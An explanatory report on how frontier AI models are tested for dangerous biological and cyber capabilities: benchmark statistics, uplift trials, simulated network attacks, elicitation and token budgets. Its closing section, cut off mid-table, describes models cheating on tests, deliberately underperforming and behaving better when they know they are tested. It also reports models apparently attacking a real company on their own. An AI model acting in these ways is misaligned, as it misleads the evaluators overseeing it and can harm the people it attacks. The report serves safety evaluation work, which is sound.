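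A model can score worse on a small benchmark by chance. Grok 4.5 scored 87.0 per cent on xAI's open-ended ProtocolQA, and Grok 4.6 scored 79.6. These percentages match 94 and 86 correct answers out of 108, the number of questions in OpenAI's version. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, a gap of eight answers would be about one and a half standard errors. Grok 4.6 may be worse at this task, but the result is weak evidence of that, especially as it scored higher than Grok 4.5 on LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions.

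A narrow published margin of error may cover only the variation between repeated runs of a test. SecureBio ran the VCT on GPT-5.5 at least ten times and reported a score of 52.0 per cent, plus or minus 0.3. Repetition shows accurately how the model does on the test's 322 questions, but not how well those questions represent virology troubleshooting in general, for which the margin could be as high as 5.5 points. The narrow margin suits a comparison between two models on the same questions, while the wider one is better for a claim about their ability in the field.

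### Construct validity

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. More questions and cleaner scoring can't make up for a lack of it. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers and benchmark makers often don't assess validity enough, which makes it hard to know what a score means.

Evaluators can check whether different tests of related abilities rank models in a similar order. When Reflection ran six SecureBio tests on 13 open models, its own model, Beam, ranked from first to eleventh depending on the test.

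| Test | What it tests | Beam's score | Beam's rank | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPCT | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| VCT, without images | Virology troubleshooting | 52% | 3 (tied) | 56.4% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 48.5% | 8 | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | Rare expert knowledge | 37.9% | 8 | 47.9% |
| Fragment Design | Dividing a DNA sequence into pieces that fit together again | 82.1% | 11 | 100% |
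| Screening Evasion | Disguising a DNA sequence from safety checks | 27.9% | 11 | 46.2% |

Some of the ranks depend on tiny differences, and the last two tests have only ten tasks each. Still, Beam did better on questions about viruses and other pathogens than on tasks that required designing something with software. No single result in the table measures "biological capability", and a developer that ran only HPCT would get a very different impression from one that ran only Fragment Design.

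Comparisons with human experts are also easy to misread. On HPCT, Beam and Kimi K3 both scored about twice SecureBio's reference figure for expert biologists. Yet when Reflection gave each of 20 novices one of the two models and asked them for a plan to reconstruct a dangerous virus, 17 scored zero. The models could answer questions that experts got wrong, but most novices couldn't use them to produce a workable plan.

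A low score can also mislead. Developers sometimes use a technique called unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, then check the result with the WMDP benchmark. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a lower score after unlearning does not show that the dangerous ability is gone.

The time horizon has a validity problem too, because a task's length depends on whom METR times. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. A job that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A time horizon is therefore closer to a comparison with a capable newcomer than with someone who knows the project. The models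 also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment, than on less messy tasks that took people equally long.

### What flawed benchmarks are still good for

Defenders of benchmarks can point out that many flaws affect all models equally, so a benchmark can give wrong scores and still put models in the right order. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible to pass, a model that solves 80 per cent of the sound tasks scores 64 per cent overall, and one that solves 70 per cent scores 56 per cent. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but the order stays the same.

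This defence is good as long as the flaws are the same for every model. If the weaker model has memorised the expected answers to half of the broken tasks, its score rises by 10 points to 66 per cent and it overtakes the stronger one. Contamination is therefore a greater threat to rankings than tests that no model can pass.

Similar reasoning applies to METR's trend. If its tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI models, every model's horizon will be too long, but the rate of growth may still be about right. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. They found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But the rate also depends on the benchmark. For 2024 models, the estimated doubling time was 143 days on METR's own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. If a developer's latest model had a horizon of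 2 hours and its next threshold was 16 hours, it would have expected to reach that threshold in 14 months at the first rate and 7 months at the second.

Models are easier to compare when one organisation runs all the tests in the same way. SecureBio does this for its public dashboard, which covers models from nine companies. It also combines results into an index of biological ability, so the comparison depends less on any one test.

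Benchmarks are most useful as a quick first screen, mainly in relative capability assessments. In these assessments, a low score is more convincing if the model scores low on several different tests and refusals don't explain the results. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the model comes close to an area of concern. Even WMDP can still screen small or specialised models, but a frontier model that scores 90 per cent on it needs a harder test.

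## What do trials with people and simulated attacks add?

Uplift trials measure what people achieve with a model's help, so they can show whether people are able to use its answers. Benchmarks can't show this because nobody has to act on the answers. In cyber security, where a model may carry out the whole attack itself, evaluators build a practice network and have the model attack it.

### How an uplift trial works

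The organisers of an uplift trial recruit participants who resemble the attacker in the threat model, then randomly assign them to a group with the AI model or a control group without it. If participants chose their own group, the most motivated might all choose the model, and the organisers couldn't separate its effect from that of motivation. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in results comes from either the model or chance, and the organisers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance could produce.

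The control group gets ordinary tools such as a search engine. A real attacker already has these, so a comparison with no tools would credit the model for information people could have found without it. Some exercises described as uplift tests have no control group. Reflection gave 20 novices one of two models, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to all six of its plant-disease teams, so the results showed how well people did with a model but not how much it helped them.

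Participants work on a safe task that requires similar skills to the dangerous one. The organisers choose the main outcome in advance and register it publicly. Otherwise they could measure many things and report the most striking result, even if it was a false positive. Ideally, the people who grade the work don't know which group produced it.

### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial ran from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund it and was consulted on the design, but had no authority over the design.

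The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were chosen at random to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants used harmless materials. They worked alone and got no instructions beyond the goals. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

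The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models more than doubling it.

The interval is this wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. Experts and experienced forecasters, whom they surveyed separately, had expected 12 and 27 per cent.

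### What the trial could have detected

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 per cent. To have that much power in a one-sided test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, which is what this trial used, the true gap between the groups must be about 2.49 standard errors. If the true success rates were 6.6 per cent without models and 20 per cent with them, the standard error of the gap would be

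√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 77) = 0.054

and 2.49 × 0.054 = 0.134, which matches the gap of 13.4 percentage points. The exact test that the trial used for its small numbers is a little stricter and raises the 20 per cent to about 21. The trial could therefore reliably detect a tripling of the success rate, but not much less. By Hong and colleagues' own calculation, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a success rate of about 12 per cent. A trial with 80 per cent power to detect a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would need roughly 250 people in each group.

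The trial is good evidence against the very large effects that many people feared, but it can't rule out a doubling of the chance that an attempt succeeds. A doubling would matter for estimates of risk because it would also double the expected number of successful attacks.

### Signs of partial help

People with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was larger and significant (79.7 against 62.5 per cent). That comparison deserves less weight, because it was one of several and leaves out people who gave up, who may have differed between the groups.

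Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a result on the registered outcome would have been. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of the steps, a larger share of the group with models reached that step, which fits the estimate.

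The models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help, mainly in getting started. People with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner, but they weren't much quicker to ask for the right ones. The models often made mistakes that novices couldn't spot. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

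Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model explain what had gone wrong. Yet those who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did not do clearly better on the cell task. Better chatbots may add little if novices mainly lack manual skill, but if they mainly lack practice with models, uplift could grow as people gain experience, even if the models stay the same.

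### Trials on paper

Most other trials assess only written answers or plans. Hong and colleagues found that earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare and either covered short tasks or had at most about ten participants.

In 2024, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students to answer questions about making a biological threat, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. Access raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic's 2026 trial with Claude Mythos Preview and other models found a much larger effect. Biologists with PhDs who had a model scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though graders considered none of the plans fully workable. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*,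 novices with models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on computer-based tasks.

These results are compatible with those of the laboratory trial. A written plan tests the part of the work that language models do best, and a grader can give credit for a step that would fail in the laboratory. Paper trials are much cheaper and can include people with rare skills, but they provide little evidence about whether people could carry out the plans. By late 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices with that year's models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on paper would also appear in the laboratory.

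### Do trials overstate the risk, or understate it?

Like other simulations, the Active Site trial removed some obstacles that a real attacker would face. Participants did not have to equip a laboratory, obtain anything suspicious, hide what they were doing or join the separate tasks into one project. Their success rates are therefore probably higher than a real attacker's would be.

A trial that gives participants the materials they need doesn't necessarily overstate a model's uplift. Suppose a model doubles the chance of success in the laboratory from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, but only one attacker in ten can obtain the materials. The model then raises the overall chance from 0.66 to 1.32 per cent, which is a much smaller increase in percentage points but still a doubling. If the model also doubles the chance of obtaining the materials, the overall chance quadruples, but the trial would show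 only a doubling. It therefore matters a great deal whether a model can help with the obstacles that the organisers removed.

Other features of the trial make uplift look too small. Participants could not study at home and each had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker could take a year and learn which questions get useful answers. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by one of the trial's senior authors, adds that other developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. It also points out that the trial covers only one threat model, a novice working in a lab.

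*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that testing novices uses the wrong threat model for the worst risks. It expects models to become dangerously helpful to experts before novices, so it recommends that trials study realistic attackers. The argument is persuasive for new weapons, where thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-2 concern well-funded teams with scientific training. It is weaker for known weapons, because there are far more novices than experts and some developers' thresholds are specifically about novices. Trials with experts are also harder to run, because there are few experts to recruit, the organisers must define success for work that nobody has done before, and the stand-in task may itself be sensitive.

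### Results that arrive late

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it on 18 February 2026. Four frontier models came out during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the results mostly concern older models. By the time of publication, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

METR accepts that a trial for every release is infeasible and proposes running one about twice a year to find out what benchmark scores mean in practice. Developers would continue to rely on benchmarks between trials. If the next trial used a model that scored 20 points higher on the same virology test and found much greater uplift, developers would have some idea of what such a rise implies, which they can't learn from a single trial. The proposal assumes that developers can tighten safeguards if a trial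 shows higher risk than expected, so it doesn't work for models that people have already downloaded.

Setup time and scarce experience limit these trials more than money does. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year to set up, and few teams have experience of doing this. It cost 1.9 million dollars, less than METR's estimate of 2.9 million for the LAB-Bench benchmark, and testing another model would add little once participants are in place. METR suggests that a rise of 15 percentage points in a future trial would have clear implications for policy, and a trial of the same size could just about detect that. To detect a smaller effect reliably, the organisers would need more people or an easier task that more of them could finish.

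### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network with deliberate weaknesses, where testers can practise attacks safely. The attacker has to complete a chain of steps, and a mistake in one can block all the later ones. AISI has experts build its ranges, and each attack begins after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network.

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company with about 20 computers on four connected networks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The model starts without passwords and has to explore the network, steal credentials, move between machines and finally take sensitive data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps are grouped into nine milestones for scoring,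 so evaluators still learn something useful when a model gets only halfway.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

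In July, AISI and the US government's testing centre, CAISSI (then called CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was about to become available for download (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The last column below gives the 95 per cent interval for each model's true success rate, calculated from its ten attempts.

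| Model | Reported | Completed The Last Ones | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3 to 45% |

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models by completions alone. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still beat the earlier one by at least this much nearly one time in five by luck. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, provides better evidence of improvement. The earlier version never finished it, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking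 industrial systems.

Even so, one completed attack shows that a model can carry out the whole sequence, and a downloadable model took only a few months to do what no model had done before April. But the range doesn't measure every difference in skill. In the same joint assessment, leading US models built complete working attacks in 20 of 41 tasks on software flaws, while Kimi K3 built none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

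Unlike an uplift trial, a range usually has no control group of human attackers with ordinary tools, so it can't show how much a skilled criminal would gain. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* considers people without those skills, and points out that a coding agent can now write and run attack scripts on demand and that a chatbot can help a beginner install the agent. The researchers also saw one model exploit progress that another model had already made on the same target. Evaluators therefore need to reset a range completely between attempts, or a later model may get credit for earlier work.

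### From a practice network to a real one

AISI's ranges have had no defenders, no software that blocks attacks and no penalty for setting off an alarm. This makes repeated attempts more useful than they would be on a real network, where the first failure might alert the security team, who could close the route before the second attempt. The models also started with access that a real attacker would have to gain first. Some real operations are far longer than those on the ranges. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* notes that an operation can take an expert weeks or months.

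AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This is still a serious finding, since many organisations are weakly defended and attackers can look for them. But these network attacks are not enough to place a model in OpenAI's High or Critical tier, because those thresholds refer to targets that are at least reasonably hardened.

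Tests without defenders can still support some comparisons between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some people accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's abilities, pointing out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. The results on The Last Ones also suggest that the two models were similar. This is a good argument against treating Mythos Preview as unique, but both models could still be dangerous.

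AISI plans to equip its ranges with active monitoring, security software and simulated responses to attacks, partly because undefended ranges are no longer hard enough for the strongest models. As of 26 October 2026, its list of publications included no results from a range with these defences. Commercial security software can change its behaviour from one day to the next, so two models tested on different days may face different defences.

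Some evidence already comes from real systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to look for security faults in a test copy of their own research platform, which runs in a defended cloud environment. The staff found several faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Because people directed the search, the exercise shows that models can help find real weaknesses, but not that they could break in alone.

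The attack on Hugging Face in July is more relevant to autonomous attacks, because OpenAI's models tried on their own to hack a real company. The Decoder reports that the company fought them off, but only with considerable effort and the help of downloadable AI models. This was a single, unplanned case without a fixed number of attempts, so it provides no success rate, and a company with better or worse defenses might have fared very differently.

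## How close do tests come to a model's full ability?

A model can have an ability and still score low on any of these tests because of how the testers ran it. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, and a test that falls short of this under-elicits the model. For example, one language model did badly on a set of software flaws until security researchers at Google gave it a new scaffold in Project Naptime. It then exploited 71 per cent of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024).

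### Why a capable model fails

A model may refuse a dangerous-sounding question that it could answer. The prompt may not make clear what kind of answer counts, or the model may lack a tool that any real user would have, such as a way to run code. The testing software may crash or cut off a slow command. The model may also run out of tokens while it is still making progress.

Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks. Of its 70 failures, 20 are refusals, 10 follow a software crash, 15 happen when the budget runs out, and 25 are wrong answers. Only the wrong answers give much evidence that the model can't do a task. Better elicitation might turn some or all of the other 45 failures into successes, so the score could be anywhere from 30 to 75 per cent. Testers have to read the records of the attempts to learn why the model failed, and even then a wrong answer may be deliberate.

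Even leading developers have missed simple ways to bring out a model's full ability. According to *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, Anthropic once acknowledged that some of its evaluations "lacked some basic elicitation techniques", such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Faults in a test can also raise a score. OpenAI had to rerun its models on ProtocolQA, the test of laboratory procedures, because an earlier version overestimated their performance (METR, 2025).

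### Removing refusals, adding tools and training on the task

Evaluators can address refusals by testing a version of the model trained further to refuse less. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b for download in August 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's methods and asked the company to report which failures were refusals and which showed a lack of ability. OpenAI published results for a version trained only to stop refusing, so readers could see how much of any further gain came from new skill.

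Better scaffolds help when a model attempts a task but lacks the tools or procedures to do it well. Testers can give it a command line, have it check and revise its work, or let several copies criticise each other's answers. They usually have to watch the model fail, fix the cause and try again. This takes time, and a scaffold that suits one model or task may not suit another.

Fine-tuning goes further by training the model on tasks like those in the test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing. It also trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges in cyber security. Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the company's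 High threshold.

That comparison depends on the quality of the training. METR advised OpenAI to use biology training data more like ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI added laboratory procedures to the data, with mistakes inserted by o3. OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, including every urgent one about elicitation.

Researchers have tested elicitation methods on models with a known hidden ability. They train a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the ability without the password. In *The Elicitation Game*, fine-tuning worked best. Showing the model a few examples or writing the start of its answer worked moderately well. Altering its internal activity directly did not work.

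These experiments test whether a method can recover an ability the researchers put there, which may be easier than finding one nobody knows about. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) also warns that training by trial and error may never find the right behaviour, and that a model may not generalise from the examples it is shown. Fine-tuning alone also doesn't show what the model could do with better tools.

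### Repeated attempts

A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

This calculation requires the success rate on each task, because a benchmark average can mislead. Suppose a model scores 5 per cent on 100 tasks. If it has a 5 per cent chance on every task, 20 attempts at each should solve about 64 of them. If it always solves the same five tasks and can't solve the rest, 20 attempts at each will still solve only five. Evaluators therefore need to repeat each task and report results for each one.

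Retries add the most risk in cyber attacks, where an attacker can often check each attempt easily, for example on their own copy of a program. Twenty plans for a laboratory procedure are much less useful if someone has to try them all to find the good one.

Research cited by METR found that, across several kinds of task, the share of problems a model solved at least once kept rising as researchers sampled up to thousands of times more answers. But when no program could check the answers, common methods of choosing among them stopped improving after several hundred samples.

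### AISI's protocol for elicitation

In July 2025, AISI published a checklist to make elicitation more consistent. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes this work as "part science, part craft", and the checklist covers both.

For the scientific part, researchers must choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a small pilot study first. They must also keep test answers out of any material they use to improve the model. They report results in a standard format and include methods that failed, so that colleagues can learn from each other.

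The checklist covers the craft of writing prompts and building scaffolds. Researchers find and fix glaring failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try the prompting techniques that might help. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms, so following the checklist doesn't guarantee that a team will find a model's full ability.

AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, who vary in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. These attackers can get very different performance from the same model. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have.

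### What larger budgets revealed

The last remedy is to let the model work longer. Until late 2025 this often made little difference, because models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, found that extra time now made more of a difference.

AISI and Irregular each ran part of their private cyber tests on older models and on models released in November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

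Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and 30 per cent at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. AISI's most expensive run cost less than 60 dollars, so at a similar price the longer run might cost up to 1,500 dollars. That might be affordable for a criminal who needs one success, but it would be expensive for an evaluator who has to repeat a hundred tasks several times.

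*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* extended the work beyond cyber security in June. The main experiment tested six models on five benchmarks, with three generations each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The study also used earlier AISI results for ten models on 71 hidden-flag tasks and five models on The Last Ones, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

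All six models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the attempt ended if it kept giving essentially the same one. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other five it learned only that its answer had been saved.

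The table compares scores at budgets typical of published evaluations with scores at the study's much larger limits. Where published budgets vary, it uses the highest.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget, in tokens | Limit in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
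| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large averages combine very different results from individual models. The FrontierMath average also comes from only 12 tasks, so a gain of 11.7 points means that each model solved between one and two more tasks on average.

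The typical software budgets in the table are already large, so the small gains from raising them don't show that budgets are unimportant. Some published evaluations of Terminal-Bench stop at about 930,000 tokens. AISI's July summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 per cent. Faulty tasks may also limit the gain on SWE-Bench Pro, since a larger budget can't help a model pass a test that rejects correct work.

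The cyber results showed the clearest need for more tokens. All ten models were still improving on the hidden-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, and no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. But on HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the typical budget. According to AISI, this is because extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack.

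On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers added 25.2 points when they were told whether they were right and 9.3 when they weren't. The larger gain is realistic for attack code, which can be tested, but much less so for open questions that only an expert could mark. Even the smaller gain is on the high side, because the study gave credit if any of a model's answers was right. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

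### Why newer models gained more

The study separates three ways a newer model can be better: reach (solving tasks that older models couldn't), reliability (solving the same tasks more consistently) and efficiency (using fewer tokens). This analysis covered six benchmarks and left out The Last Ones. Newer models had greater reach on all six and greater reliability on all but HealthBench, but they used significantly fewer tokens on only four.

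AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This has little effect on an older model's score, because the model would have failed those tasks anyway, but it lowers the score of a newer model that could have completed some of them.

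The token budget can change how close the frontier appears to be to a threshold. On AISI's cyber tasks, the best models had an 80 per cent success rate on tasks about 2 hours long with 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks about 14 hours long with 50 million. For models released in the previous year, the growth trend was also about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. The newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks.

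### A curve instead of a score

These results are a good reason to report success at a range of costs. If success levels off at a modest budget, a single score is enough, as METR points out. If it is still rising when the test ends, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. Reporting the range also shows what attackers with different budgets could achieve.

A related measure is cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose that, in AISI's example, the 2-million-token attempts cost 1 dollar each and the 50-million-token attempts cost 25 dollars. At success rates of 5 and 30 per cent, a success costs 20 dollars with short attempts and about 83 dollars with long ones. Short attempts are cheaper per success here, but they would never succeed on a task that needs at least 30 million tokens, no matter how many an attacker made.

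A test can be realistic even if it costs a lot to run. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from taking on a larger task, which would also cost more if a person did it. For example, 60 dollars is cheap for a job that would take an expert 20 hours.

An apparent plateau in the curves may come from a time limit or from poor handling of long records. The AISI study also took its low-budget results from the early part of long attempts, and METR notes that a model that knew its budget was small might work differently. It is unclear how much this matters.

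### How hard should evaluators try?

Some people want evaluators to get the best performance they can from a model. Researchers have often drawn new abilities out of a model long after its release, when the developer can no longer recall downloaded copies. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's ability, because further training or a new scaffold may let it succeed at tasks it had failed.

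*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines a model's full capability as what it can do with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. Testers can always find another way to improve a score, so "maximum" effort has no natural end. The researchers think doing more than an attacker would is probably too conservative, and that the extra effort should go into other safety work. They leave open how much elicitation is appropriate.

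It is sensible for a developer to match its elicitation effort to an attacker's when testing for misuse of a model on its own servers, where it can limit fine-tuning and watch for suspicious use. But the developer has to say which attacker it has in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company half marks on this point because the company listed elicitation methods without linking them to what attackers would do.

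The two positions differ less for a downloadable model, because one capable group can improve the model and share the result with people who couldn't have improved it themselves. METR's review of gpt-oss shows how much can depend on the assumed attacker. OpenAI's threat model covered people with limited resources, so METR did not have to consider a biology company that retrained the model extensively and published the new version. That seems a serious omission, because a company could do this without intending harm.

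Matching testers' effort to an attacker's also fails when the threat is the model itself, because a misaligned model might use abilities that no person has managed to draw out.

According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must use state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation. They must also match the abilities of potential attackers and the way people are expected to use the model.

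### Safety margins

A safety margin is a compromise between these positions. The developer makes a reasonable effort to draw out the model's abilities, then allows for any the tests missed by acting when the model comes within a set distance of the threshold. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends conservative thresholds for this reason. The EU code also calls for risk tiers with built-in margins, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

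It is hard to choose how large the margin should be. Suppose a developer's cyber threshold is a model that can reliably complete 8-hour tasks, and the developer tests with 2.5 million tokens. With a threefold margin, it would act once a model could complete tasks of 2 hours 40 minutes in testing. On AISI's figures, the best models would measure 2 hours and pass, although they could manage 14 hours with a larger token budget. A fourfold margin would lower the trigger to 2 hours, which these models would reach. A sevenfold margin would match the full gap between 2 and 14 hours, but the developer would then have to act at about 70 minutes, even if a model gained little from more tokens.

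A margin based on older models would be too small if newer ones gain more from the same elicitation techniques. The estimate that elicitation is worth five to twenty times more training compute also leaves uncertain the size of the margin, which could be anywhere from a little over two doublings of compute to more than four. Anthropic dropped its requirement for a margin because it could not justify a particular size.

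Developers can reduce the part of the margin that covers known techniques by using those techniques in their tests. AISI is trying to establish "minimum informative budgets", above which extra tokens no longer let a model complete new tasks, and to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. The margin would still have to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. For a model on the developer's servers, the margin only has to last until the next test, but for a downloadable model it has to last for as long as people use the files.

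## What if the model cheats or knows it is being tested?

A test can go wrong because of what the model does during it, as well as because of poor elicitation by the testers. Cheating usually makes a capability score too high, since the model gets credit for a task it didn't really do. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes the score too low. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, mainly affects behaviour tests, because the model may then behave better than it would in use.

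If a model cheats on a test for a dangerous capability, its inflated score may lead the developer to add safeguards it didn't need. A more serious problem is that the score can make later models look safer than they are, because developers also judge new models by comparing them with older ones. Suppose an older model scored 60 per cent partly by cheating, and its developer judged it safe to release. A new model that scores 58 per cent without cheating would look slightly weaker, though it may be considerably more capable.

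### How often models cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking an unintended shortcut to a task's goal by acting outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI looked for cheating in hidden-flag tasks, where a model is allowed to hack only the target. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A language-model monitor read the record of each run, and AISI checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had found. The monitor may still have missed some cheating, so the measured cheating rates are lower limits.

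AISI tested five models, with 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The last column below gives a 95 per cent interval for each rate. These intervals assume the runs are independent, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11 to 18% |
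| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 10 to 16% |
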